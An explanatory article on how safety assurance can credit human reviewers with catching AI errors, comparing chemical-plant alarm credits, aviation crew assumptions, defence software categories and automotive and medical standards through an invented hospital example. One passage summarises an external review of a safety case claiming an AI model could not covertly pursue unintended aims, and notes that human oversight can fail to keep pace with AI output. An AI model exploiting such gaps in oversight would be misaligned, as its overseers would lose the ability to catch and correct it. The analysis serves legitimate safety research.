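# Whether users' detection of AI errors can be credited in safety assurance

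## What it means to credit a person with catching errors

Safety assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and railways, and there is now demand for it in artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI systems have a person overseeing them, such as a doctor who reads the suggested dose, a driver with hands near the wheel, or an operator who can press stop. Arguments that such a system is safe often depend on that person noticing when the AI is wrong. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that the partial automation of tasks such as diagnosis and driving has so far assumed human oversight as a central way of reducing risk. Whether a safety argument may rely on that assumption, and how much, is partly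 a quantitative question, and stating it requires some terms.

### Hazards, safeguards and safety cases

A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of an autopilot that pitches an aircraft's nose down without being commanded to. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A safeguard is anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a fire extinguisher, an automatic shut-off or a second person checking the work. Residual risk is what remains when all the safeguards are in place. It is rarely zero, so somebody has to decide whether it is small enough.

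Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers develop critical systems. The engineers first describe the system and its surroundings, including the people it interacts with. They look for hazards and write safety requirements that limit how often each dangerous failure may happen. They check that the requirements cover the hazards, then build the system and verify that it meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all failures of modern aircraft to the check on the requirements or the steps leading up to it, rather than to verification. Engineers also decide during that check what part people will play in keeping the system safe, so a wrong assumption about a pilot or a doctor enters at the weakest point of the process.

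The result goes into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) includes a definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Habli and colleagues date the practice to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Regulators moved from prescribing how to build things to setting goals, and left companies to argue that they had met them. A company must therefore defend its own assumptions about its operators.

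Bloomfield and Rushby say a finished case has to support two judgements: how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. The first might be "fewer than one failure in a billion hours" and the second "95% confident", which they read as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. Both judgements also apply to people. A hospital might believe that its doctors catch nine errors in ten but have almost no grounds for that belief.

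### What a safeguard is worth

Engineers measure a safeguard by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. A person checking an AI system is needed when an output is wrong, and fails by not catching the error. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that users notice and correct before harm. The miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate, is the user's probability of failure on demand.

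The risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability. With *d* for the detection rate:

risk reduction factor = 1 / (1 − *d*)

A safeguard that fails one time in ten has a factor of 10. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives the same factor for a failure probability of 0.1 in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for its inspectors of chemical, oil and gas sites.

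In an invented example used here and in later sections, a group of hospitals has an AI system draft 100,000 medication instructions a year, and a doctor reads and signs each one. One in 200 drafts contains a harmful error, such as a dose ten times too large or a drug the patient is allergic to, which makes 500 harmful drafts a year. The example leaves out the pharmacist and the nurse, whose checks would be separate safeguards.

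| Doctors' detection rate | Miss rate | Harmful instructions that get through each year | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 500 | 1 |
| 35% | 0.65 | 325 | about 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 250 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 50 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 5 | 100 |

The factor rises slowly at first, then very quickly, as doctors catch a larger share of the errors. Doctors who catch half of them spare 250 patients a year, but the factor is only 2. Catching 90% gives a factor of 10, and catching 95% gives 20. The large factors, which would help a safety case most, are therefore also the most sensitive to a small mistake in measuring the rate.

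Factors matter because engineers multiply them. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a hazardous sequence of events by itself, whether or not the other safeguards work. Two layers that each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, let through one event in a hundred. If one cause can defeat both, multiplying underestimates the risk. The Process Improvement Institute (2011), a process-safety consultancy, lists what a layer, whether a valve or a person, needs before anyone may count it: it must be independent of the other layers and of the event that starts the sequence, capable of the job, kept in working order, and proven to have the failure probability that the analysis assigns it.

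### Credit

In safety assurance, credit is the reduction in risk that the people making a safety argument may claim for a safeguard. Guidance by Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers changes to the human actions "credited" in the safety analyses of nuclear plants. Chemical engineers use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), a method of adding up protection layers. In *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, one LOPA credit stands for a failure probability of 0.1.

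The credit given to a safeguard can differ from how much it actually reduces risk. A doctor who earns no credit still reads the drafts and catches errors, but the hospital may not rely on her in its safety argument. Giving credit allows another part of the system to be worse. Suppose the hospitals and their regulator agree that at most 50 harmful instructions a year may get past the doctors. With no credit for the doctors, the AI system may produce a harmful draft at most once in 2,000. With credit for a factor of 10, once in 200 is enough, and the system in the example passes. If the doctors actually catch only 35%, then 325 harmful instructions get through, six and a half times the agreed limit, while the safety case still gives the figure as 50. Undeserved credit therefore does more harm than a useless safeguard would, because it leads people to relax the requirement on the AI.

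There are still good reasons to include people in the calculation. In a later paper, the Process Improvement Institute (2017) argues that a person's response to an alarm can be a great safeguard, since a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. A doctor can do something similar when she knows why an odd-looking dose is right for a patient. But in its earlier paper, the institute calls it troublesome to estimate the likelihood of human error and to measure the error rate at a site, and gives this as one reason why some companies allow a human layer no credit.

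### Present, responsible, reliable

Discussions of human oversight tend to run together three different facts about the person at the end of the line.

Crediting a person with catching errors can mean that the person is present. The workflow has a step called "doctor reviews draft", and a signature records that it happened. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that including reviewers in a process diagram does not establish whether they can recognise the relevant errors. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer is formally there but lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority to judge independently. It adds that when a high rate of outputs are approved unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be a formality.

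Suppose the invented hospitals' logs record 175 corrected errors in a year. Doctors would produce that record if they caught 35% of 500 errors or 90% of about 194, and in both cases over 99.8% of drafts would go through unchanged. Nobody can tell from the log whether the doctors' checking is excellent or poor without also knowing how many errors there were to find.

The person is also responsible. A doctor who signs for a dose answers for any harm it causes. This may be fair, and it may make her more careful, but it doesn't show how often harm occurs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, and that creates an illusion of control.

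A safety argument needs the person to catch errors reliably. Gaube and colleagues include this in their definition by judging oversight on how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The person must be present, and being responsible may help, but only reliable detection reduces risk and can earn credit. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking and judging for oneself, is one well-known reason why a person can be present and responsible and still miss the error.

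Even careful safety arguments can treat the presence of human oversight as evidence that it is reliable. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, partly by comparing the model to employees under ordinary oversight. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion, under the heading of unjustified reliance on human oversight. They found that DeepMind had not adequately specified what the oversight consisted of in operational terms. Without that description, nobody can work out how often the oversight would miss errors. They also doubted the comparison with employees, because an AI system can work faster than people and produce more than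 they can realistically review.

### The argument for credit

Spelled out, the argument that a user's checking deserves credit has five premises:

1. The error is visible to the user.
2. The user notices it.
3. The user has the time and the means to correct it.
4. The user's misses do not cluster where the AI errs.
5. Somebody has shown the claimed rate, and it stays true in service.

Visibility, noticing and correcting are close to the three conditions in Gaube and colleagues' account, where error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The detection rate is the product of three shares: the share of errors that are visible, the share of visible errors that the user notices, and the share of noticed errors that the user corrects in time. If each share is 90%, the detection rate is 73%, about 136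 of the 500 harmful drafts get through, and the factor is 3.7. For the detection rate to reach 90% with equal shares, each has to be about 96.5%.

The premise about clustering is needed because doctors may catch one kind of error more often than another. The hospitals might plant misplaced decimal points in some drafts and find that doctors catch 90% of them. But suppose the AI seldom misplaces a decimal point, and mostly goes wrong when a patient's record omits an allergy. The doctor reads the same record, so she is likely to miss what the AI missed, and the 90% rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 500 errors that matter will be caught. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise warn that engineers cannot simply assume that a main software component and an independently developed back-up fail independently.

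The premise about evidence is different because it can fail even when the doctors are catching errors well. They may be catching 90% without anyone having measured it, in which case patients are safer but the claim is still unsupported. Or the hospitals may have measured 90% in the first month, before the doctors got used to drafts that were nearly always right. Gan and Gan stress that an organisation has to maintain its ability to find errors, since automation can take away the practice that sustained it.

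People who accept this vocabulary still disagree about how much credit to give. Some would give none. The doctor would stay involved, but the AI system would have to meet the safety target without her, if necessary with a guard, which is a separate, simpler mechanism that blocks any output that breaks a safety rule. Others would give limited credit under certain conditions. A user who has enough time and an independent view of the case would count for at most a fixed factor, such as the 10 that follows from HSE's typical assumption that plant operators fail one time in ten. A third group would give as much credit as trials support, so doctors who caught 98% of errors in a sound trial would count for a factor of 50.

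The invented hospitals have a limit of 50 harmful instructions a year. How often the AI system may produce a harmful draft depends on how much credit users get for catching errors. The limit allows one harmful draft in 2,000 with no credit, one in 200 if the credit is capped at a factor of ten, and one in 40 if the credit is based on the trial.

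## How standards credit plant operators and flight crews

Chemical plants and airliners relied on people to back up machines long before anyone proposed this for AI, so the engineers who approve them have had to decide how much safety credit to give those people. Chemical engineers assign a number, usually a tenfold reduction in risk. Aviation regulators judge whether a crew could reasonably be expected to cope, without assigning a number. The US military uses the person's role to decide how thoroughly engineers must check the software.

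### Adding up the layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) deals with one accident sequence at a time. The analyst starts with the initiating event, which is the breakdown or mistake that sets the sequence going, and estimates how many times a year it happens. She then lists the protection layers, gives each a probability of failure on demand, and multiplies:

frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

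If the calculated frequency is higher than the tolerable frequency, the plant needs another layer of protection or a better one. Analysts often work backwards from the tolerable frequency to find how reliable an automatic shutdown must be.

*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) works through such a case, in which an operator mistakenly closes the valve that feeds a tank about once in ten years. The level drops and an alarm sounds. If nobody responds, an automatic trip must act before the discharge pump's seal is damaged and leaks, possibly injuring people nearby. The tolerable frequency of this accident is once in a thousand years. The calculation credits the operator's response to the alarm, and the right-hand column below shows the same case without that credit.

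| | With credit for the alarm response | Without credit |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closed by mistake | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Failure probability claimed for the operator's response | 0.1 | 1 |
| How often the automatic trip has to act | 0.01 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Tolerable frequency of the accident | 0.001 a year | 0.001 a year |
| Failure probability allowed for the trip | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The credit allows the plant to install a trip that is ten times less reliable. If the plant does so and its operators ignore the alarm, the accident happens about once every hundred years, ten times as often as the plant tolerates.

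This operator probably should not get the credit. Rajeshkumar requires that the person who responds be someone other than the person who caused the event, and his example never mentions a second operator. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) explain the rule in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*. If an operator made the mistake because he was tired, distracted or poorly instructed, he will probably still be so when the alarm sounds. If he is alone at the controls, the right-hand column applies and the plant needs the better trip.

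### Where the factor of ten comes from

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. Analysts read it together with guidance from the International Society of Automation and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. In his review of how these documents treat operators, Rajeshkumar gives a failure probability of 0.1 as the typical limit on credit for an operator. He allows more credit only if it is supported by a human reliability analysis, which estimates error rates from the task and the working conditions. Bridges and colleagues, process-safety consultants, treat 0.1 as the limit for LOPA.

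They also think 0.1 is close to the best people can do. With excellent control of staffing, procedures, fatigue and equipment, they expect about one mistake in 100 steps when people follow a procedure. For diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm, they expect a failure about one time in ten, or slightly less often. Responding to an alarm is harder because people must work out what is wrong.

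To earn the credit, a plant has to meet several conditions:

- A distinct alarm, reading or sample result tells the operator that the process has passed a set limit.
- A written guide gives the steps for confirming that the alarm is real, finding the cause and fixing it.
- The operator has enough time to notice, decide and act.
- Everyone who might have to respond, including stand-ins on every shift, has trained for it and practises it.
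- The alarm and the person responding are independent of whatever caused the problem and of every other layer in the calculation.

The time condition is the easiest to make precise. Process safety time runs from when the process goes wrong to when it is too late to prevent the accident. Bridges and colleagues usually give the operator half of that time to notice the alarm, decide what to do and do it. They also want this allowance to be more than ten minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, or more than five if everything can be done from the control room. They allow five minutes for the decision in a simple process with little to diagnose and ten in a complex one. They cite older estimates that operators in nuclear control rooms have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with ten minutes and a 99% chance with forty. When a process becomes dangerous within ten seconds, Rajeshkumar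 rules out a human response and requires an automatic one.

Bridges and colleagues' table of decision times also covers a fault the operator has never met before. They treat that case as outside LOPA, so a plant gets no credit for an operator who would have to diagnose it.

A shared instrument can also remove independence, though less obviously than an operator correcting himself. Bridges and colleagues reproduce an analysis of a group of storage tanks in which an operator relying on a level gauge might fail to switch away from a tank that is running low. A low-level alarm tied to that same gauge gets no credit, because the gauge is part of the cause. An alarm from a separate instrument that left more than an hour to switch tanks could get credit, but only after the site had described the response in a written guide and had every operator practise it once a year.

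Bridges and colleagues ask companies to support a claimed failure probability of 0.1 with evidence, preferably from drills. They reject the assumption, made by some companies, that a procedure and a training programme are enough. They report drill results from three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. In each drill, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. The companies ran 98 drills covering twelve alarm responses, and the operators passed every one, usually in less than half the time allowed.

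The drills are good evidence about whether operators know what to do, but weaker evidence for the full 0.1. Each alarm got between five and twelve drills, and operators who fail one time in ten would still pass five in a row 59% of the time. The results are convincing only when all 98 drills are pooled, which the companies defend by saying that operators did equally well on every alarm. Bridges and colleagues would also double any observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event. A bigger gap, which they acknowledge, is that the drills did not test whether an operator would notice the alarm, since the supervisor had just handed him a card about it.

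### Those who give nothing and those who give more

Practitioners disagree about the factor of 10. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013), a conference paper on alarm management, some allow no credit because human behaviour is unreliable, while others claim a factor above 10.

The paper makes a good argument against the most generous claims. An alarm response depends on equipment as well as a person, because a sensor has to detect the problem and a display has to show it. In the paper's example calculations, the equipment alone fails 4.5% of the time with ordinary control hardware and 2.4% with safety-rated hardware, so even a perfect operator could not bring the failure probability of the whole response down to 0.01. With ordinary hardware, a plant that claims a failure probability of 0.1 is in effect claiming that its operators fail only about 6%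 of the time.

If a plant has not reviewed its alarms and shown that they perform well, the same paper recommends a failure probability of at least 0.5, which limits the credit to a factor of 2, and in some cases it recommends no credit. Operators who face frequent false alarms, or hundreds of alarms at once, can't be expected to pick out the one that matters.

Even well-trained operators cannot respond to an alarm that the equipment fails to raise, as the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England showed. A tank's level sensor failed, so its high-level alarm never reached the operator. An independent safety switch then failed to raise an alarm or shut off the flow. The tank overflowed, and the fire caused losses of about £1 billion.

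Bridges and colleagues reply to the sceptics that instruments fail too. But they also list devices that do much better than a person. One is a captive key, which an operator needs to move one valve but can't remove until another is in the right position. It gets a factor of 100 and costs $500 to $1,000. A swing elbow, a section of pipe that can connect to only one line at a time, gets 1,000. A plant that gives its operators no credit may therefore have a cheap alternative, at least for mistakes that a mechanical device can prevent.

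### Flight crews

*AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2024, describes an acceptable way to meet the agency's system-safety rule for large aircraft. Its severity classes and probability terms match those in AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance. Both require failures with worse effects to be rarer. A "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's workload, may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and about once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

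An aircraft manufacturer can count the crew's response when it classifies how severe a failure is. Suppose a fault would be hazardous if the pilots did nothing, but only major if they responded correctly. If the FAA accepts that they will respond correctly, it allows the fault to occur a hundred times as often. That is ten times the credit usually available for a plant operator's response.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. Instead, it asks the manufacturer to verify that the aircraft gives the indication the crew needs, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the required action in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists judge this together, using simulator or flight tests for complex situations. If the indication is recognisable and the action does not overload the crew, the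 manufacturer may assume in its analysis that the crew completes the action successfully. Chemical engineers, by contrast, assume that even well-trained operators fail one time in ten.

The FAA limits this generous credit in other ways. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or put the crew's other safety tasks at risk. The manufacturer must describe the action in the flight manual and consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and it may not use crew action as a substitute for proper system design. These conditions narrow the cases in which crew action earns credit, but they don't specify how often a crew will fail when all of them are met.

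That omission has drawn attention since the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the safety recommendations that followed the accidents. GAMA (2023) included assumptions about flight crews and pilot response time among its twelve main topics, and recommended that the industry develop a way to analyse flight-crew error. GAMA (2024) then published a general method for predicting such errors, but manufacturers don't have to use it.

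The FAA's rule requires the aircraft to inform the crew in time to act when a condition could lead to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome unless they deal with it. The FAA wants indications to be timely, obvious, clear and unambiguous. A warning that calls for immediate action must be "rousing" and must come while the crew can still prevent the accident. Designers also have to keep false alerts down. Losing the warning counts as a failure itself, and it is classed as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. If an unnoticed fault would be catastrophic, the combination of that fault and a failed warning has to meet the one-in-a-billion limit.

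### When the display is wrong

A warning helps only with a fault that the aircraft can detect. In the FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), guidance on electronic flight displays, the agency separates wrong data that the system flags or the crew can easily spot from wrong data that the crew can hardly detect and so take to be correct. It calls a display of the second sort "misleading". It often treats misleading data as worse than having no data, as some of its example ratings show:

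| Information | Display lost | Display misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (pitch and roll), both pilots' main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Barometric altitude, both pilots' main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Required readings for more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Required readings for a single engine | Major | Major |
| Vertical speed, both pilots | Major | Major |

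Pilots know when a main display goes blank and can turn to the standby instruments, but they may fly by a display that shows a plausible but wrong pitch angle. Even when two displays disagree, the FAA notes that the crew may not be able to tell which is right. Engine instruments that overstate thrust during take-off pose a more direct danger, because the aircraft may run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle. The FAA rates this error catastrophic for that reason and has kept the rating through repeated debate.

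Losing data can be as serious as displaying misleading data, or more so. Losing every attitude display, including the standby, is also catastrophic. So is losing every heading display, whereas a misleading heading on both pilots' main displays is rated only major to hazardous. The severity depends on what the crew can still fly by and whether they know they need it.

To make hidden errors visible, the FAA recommends that designers include a monitor for primary flight information. When the monitor finds an error, the display should remove the reading or put an X through it so that nobody uses it. The monitor must not share the fault it is looking for, so the processor that produced the reading should not also check it. AI errors that raise no alarm would need a similar monitor before users could be credited with detecting them on these terms.

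### Kegworth

Flight crews can misdiagnose a failure even when their instruments are accurate. On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was flying from London Heathrow to Belfast when part of a fan blade in its left engine failed about 13 minutes after take-off, according to the FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 737-400*. The aircraft shook heavily, smoke and fumes entered the flight deck, and the left engine's readings fluctuated. The crew believed the right engine had failed, so they reduced its thrust and later shut it down.

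The shaking stopped as soon as the pilots throttled back the right engine, which reinforced their mistake. According to Code7700, a flying website, neither pilot identified the real problem from the engine instruments, and with the right engine at idle they could no longer compare the two. The left engine eventually failed, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth, short of East Midlands Airport. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-4Y0 G-OBME, Sunday 8 January 1989* reports that 47 of the 126 people on board died.

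The crew had many signals, including instrument readings that were evidence against their diagnosis, but none clearly identified the failed engine. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found in its *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400* (1990) that the combination of vibration, noise, shuddering and a smell of fire was outside the crew's training and experience. In a chemical plant, this would be close to the unfamiliar fault for which Bridges and colleagues allow no credit. They also ask for a closer analysis when an operator gets no feedback on whether an action has worked, whereas the Kegworth pilots got feedback that misled them. The FAA now lists shutting down a healthy engine after a different one fails among the effects that display designers have to consider.

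### How far the person stands from the software

The calculations so far depend on failure rates, which engineers can't estimate for software as they do for a valve. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, its standard for system safety, has them look instead at how much control the software has over the hardware and how severe an accident could be. It sorts software into five control categories:

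| Category | What stands between the software and an accident |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Nothing that could detect the fault and intervene in time |
| Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms that have time to intervene, or an operator who must act immediately on what the software displays |
| Redundant fault tolerant | A person or another system that must complete the command, or make the decision, together with several independent mechanisms against each hazard |
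| Influential | An operator who uses the information, but does not have to act to prevent an accident |
| No safety impact | The software neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information |

According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, the standard combines the control category with one of four severity levels to give a criticality index, which sets the minimum work that engineers must do on the software. At the most critical level, they analyse the requirements, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Less critical software needs less of this work. The standard therefore credits a person by requiring less checking of the software, without claiming how often the person catches errors.

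The standard gives little credit for an operator who is the only safeguard. If the operator must act immediately on what the software displays, the software is classed as semi-autonomous, and where people could die it gets the same top criticality index as autonomous software. It moves down to the redundant category only if the system also has several independent safeguards.

The invented hospitals' AI system would be hard to place in the lower categories. Its drafts can't count as influential, because the doctor has to act to prevent harm when a draft is wrong. To count as redundant, the system would need independent checks besides the doctor. The comparison has some basis, since AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, lists hazards from artificial intelligence among those engineers must assess under the standard.

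### Responding and searching

Plant operators and flight crews get most of their credit for responding to a signal. Someone has already decided which condition matters, installed something to detect it, and taught people what to do when it appears. Under both the chemical engineers' rules and the FAA's, people get little credit for noticing without a prompt that the machine is wrong.

Standards give some credit for problems that operators and crews detect. Bridges and colleagues allow an operator to detect a problem on regular rounds or from a laboratory sample. If rounds are every four hours, they count detection as taking at least four hours, which leaves no time to respond in many accidents. The FAA allows credit for periodic checks by the crew, and lets manufacturers assume that people will discover obvious failures in normal operation. But it calls crew checks an undesirable way to find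 hidden faults that could contribute to a serious accident, and does not want them used where reliable monitoring is practical. In all these cases, the person knows what to look at, such as a tank level or a backup system. A doctor reviewing an AI system's drafts has a much more open-ended search, because almost any part of a draft might be wrong.

The hospitals could make the doctor's task more like the plant operator's by adding a separate program that compares each dose with a safe range and raises an alert. Suppose it flags 300 of the 500 harmful drafts a year. If the alerts met all the conditions for an alarm response, the hospitals could credit the doctors with the usual factor of ten on those 300, leaving 30. They could claim no credit for the 200 drafts that raised no alert, so they would have to assume 230 harmful instructions a year. That is an overall reduction by a factor of about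 2.2, and the total is still well above the agreed limit of 50. Even if the doctors responded perfectly to every alert, the 200 unflagged drafts would exceed the limit.

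## How standards count drivers and clinicians

Car drivers get much less training than plant operators or pilots, and they have no yearly drills for faults such as the car suddenly pulling to one side. Car makers still count on them to cope with some faults, and makers of medical devices count on doctors and nurses to follow instructions. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, uses an estimate of how well drivers would cope with a fault in setting requirements for the car's designers. The medical standards rank the measures for controlling a risk and put instructions to users last.

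### How a driver lowers the integrity level

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazardous event, such as the brakes failing on a motorway, in three ways:

- Severity is how bad the injuries could be. The top class, S3, covers fatal injuries and injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous. The top class, E4, typically covers situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
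- Controllability is how likely the driver, or someone else at risk, is to gain enough control to avoid the harm.

The ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The table keeps severity at S3 and exposure at E4, so only the assumption about the driver changes.

| Controllability class | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm | Integrity level |
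|---|---|---|
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | Fewer than 90% | D |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |

There is also a class C0, for events that people can control in general, and these get no integrity level at all.

A lower level means less work for the designers. For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at level D, and less than one in 10 million at levels C and B. A C2 rating therefore relaxes the hardware target by a factor of ten, about the same credit a chemical plant gets for an operator who responds to an alarm. Software has no such target, so the level instead determines how thoroughly engineers develop and test it. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* gives the example of a strict form of test coverage, in which tests must show that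 each condition in a program's decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard highly recommends it at level D, but the article describes it as optional at the lower levels.

The percentages come from an annex that offers guidance rather than requirements, and they are shares of drivers rather than events. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes wording in which C2 means that 90% or more of drivers or other traffic participants "are usually able to avoid harm". This doesn't mean that drivers avoid harm in 90% of cases, because "usually" doesn't specify how often each of those drivers fails.

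### What a rating rests on

Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, describe trying to apply the method at Protean Electric, which makes electric motors that sit inside a car's wheels. If one motor fails, the car pulls to one side. They argue that severity depends mostly on the physics of the crash and that exposure is measured from how people drive. This leaves controllability as the main rating a designer can influence, for instance by limiting how hard a failed motor can pull. They also found it the hardest rating to support. The standard gives examples of what a driver might do, mostly keeping to the intended path or braking, but is less clear about how to gather evidence that drivers will do it.

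Ellims and Monkhouse found that drivers' steering reactions are much more dependable than their braking. Earlier studies of steering faults had found that drivers start to correct the steering within about a fifth of a second, too fast for conscious thought. Ellims and Monkhouse estimated reaction times in 89 test runs with simulated motor faults, and the results fitted a reflex of under half a second. Drivers already steer against a pull in gusts of wind. Braking reaction times in the research they cite range from 0.32 seconds to more than four, and many drivers in an emergency never brake at all. One of the two researchers needed at least a second to work out what flashing amber lights on the car in front meant.

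The tests support a good rating for a fault that drivers can feel and already know how to correct. They involved one vehicle, and a driver taking part in a fault test is probably more prepared for a fault than one in ordinary driving. Ellims and Monkhouse say that in unfamiliar events, nobody can be sure what a driver will do after the first half second.

Accident records can't show how often drivers cope, because they omit the occasions when drivers coped. Engineers can run trials instead. Under the standard's guidance, a trial in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope counts as support for a C2 rating.

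### Drivers who supervise

ISO 26262 lets engineers assume that the driver has a licence, is fit to drive and obeys traffic laws, including the duty to take care. This is a fairly mild assumption when she is steering, because her hands are on the wheel and she feels the car pull. When she only supervises a car that steers itself, the same assumption must also include that she is paying attention. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes controllability for automated vehicles as the ability to override the automation and avoid injury. To do this, the driver first has to notice that something is wrong.

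Suppose a lane-keeping system suddenly steers towards oncoming traffic at high speed, and the event is rated S3 and E4. If the car maker assumes an attentive driver who corrects the steering at once, it might rate the event C2 and build the system to level C. If it assumes the driver is looking at her phone, the same fault is rated C3 and the level is D. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly drivers really take back control, but the car maker has to choose a rating before the car goes on sale.

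In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied ISO 26262 to a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. They considered different levels of automation when they assigned integrity levels, and their safety requirements include some for sensors that monitor whether the driver is aware. Such sensors let the car check part of what the integrity rating assumes about the driver.

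An automated system can also be dangerous when nothing in it has malfunctioned. A camera may work as designed and still fail to pick out a pale lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a system's design or from misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen, such as a driver coming to trust the system and no longer watching the road. The standard has manufacturers consider how misuse could make a dangerous event harder to control, so they can't assume that drivers will stay alert just because the manual instructs them to.

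UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should cover. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a company can't rely on an attentive driver to fill a gap in its safety argument. The argument may still depend on other people, such as the technicians who clean the sensors, but the company then needs evidence that they do what it claims. Neither standard gives a figure for how often a supervising driver catches an error, so a company that wants to claim one needs its own evidence.

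### The medical order of controls

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the law. When a risk is too high, the manufacturer must consider three kinds of control in a set order. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* explains these controls with examples. He works for Philips and led the working group responsible for the standard's 2019 edition.

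1. Inherently safe design removes the danger, as when a manufacturer designs a single-use device so that nobody can use it twice.
2. Protective measures, in the device or in the way it is made, reduce the chance or severity of harm. They include covers, barriers and alarms.
3. Information for safety tells users what to do or avoid, through warnings, instructions and training.

An alarm belongs in the second group even though it prevents harm only if somebody responds. A program that flags dangerous doses in the invented hospitals would therefore be a protective measure. The doctor's own reading of an unflagged draft is harder to classify. Because she isn't part of the device, the manufacturer can influence her mainly through instructions and training, so any credit for her reading falls under the last and weakest kind of control.

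A manufacturer may credit a doctor's detection of errors without stating a number for it. The manufacturer can split the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. If the hazardous situation is a wrong draft on the doctor's screen, the second probability includes her miss rate. Van Vroonhoven also discourages manufacturers from estimating a theoretical risk without a control that is always part of the design. That is sensible for an insulating cover, but if the software never releases a draft without a signature, a manufacturer might treat the signature as part of the design too and estimate only the risk that remains after it. The file would then contain no separate estimate of how many errors the doctor catches.

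### Whether warnings and instructions count

For several years it was unclear whether European manufacturers could claim any risk reduction for the information they gave users. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 kept the requirements of the 2007 international text, which listed information for safety as a risk control. But it added annexes listing "content deviations", places where the standard departed from European law. According to the seventh, as published in the British Standards Institution's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012), manufacturers "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction to the information given to the users".

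The 2012 edition kept information for safety on the list of controls, although secondary accounts sometimes say it was removed. The deviation appears only in the annexes, which are informative. It is in the annexes on general medical devices and laboratory diagnostics, but not in the one on active implants such as pacemakers.

The reasoning behind it was also rather thin. European law required manufacturers to inform users about residual risks, and the annexes stated that information given to users therefore doesn't reduce risk any further. A warning that a heated probe may burn the skin does describe a residual risk, but an instruction to remove the probe after ten minutes may prevent a burn if people follow it.

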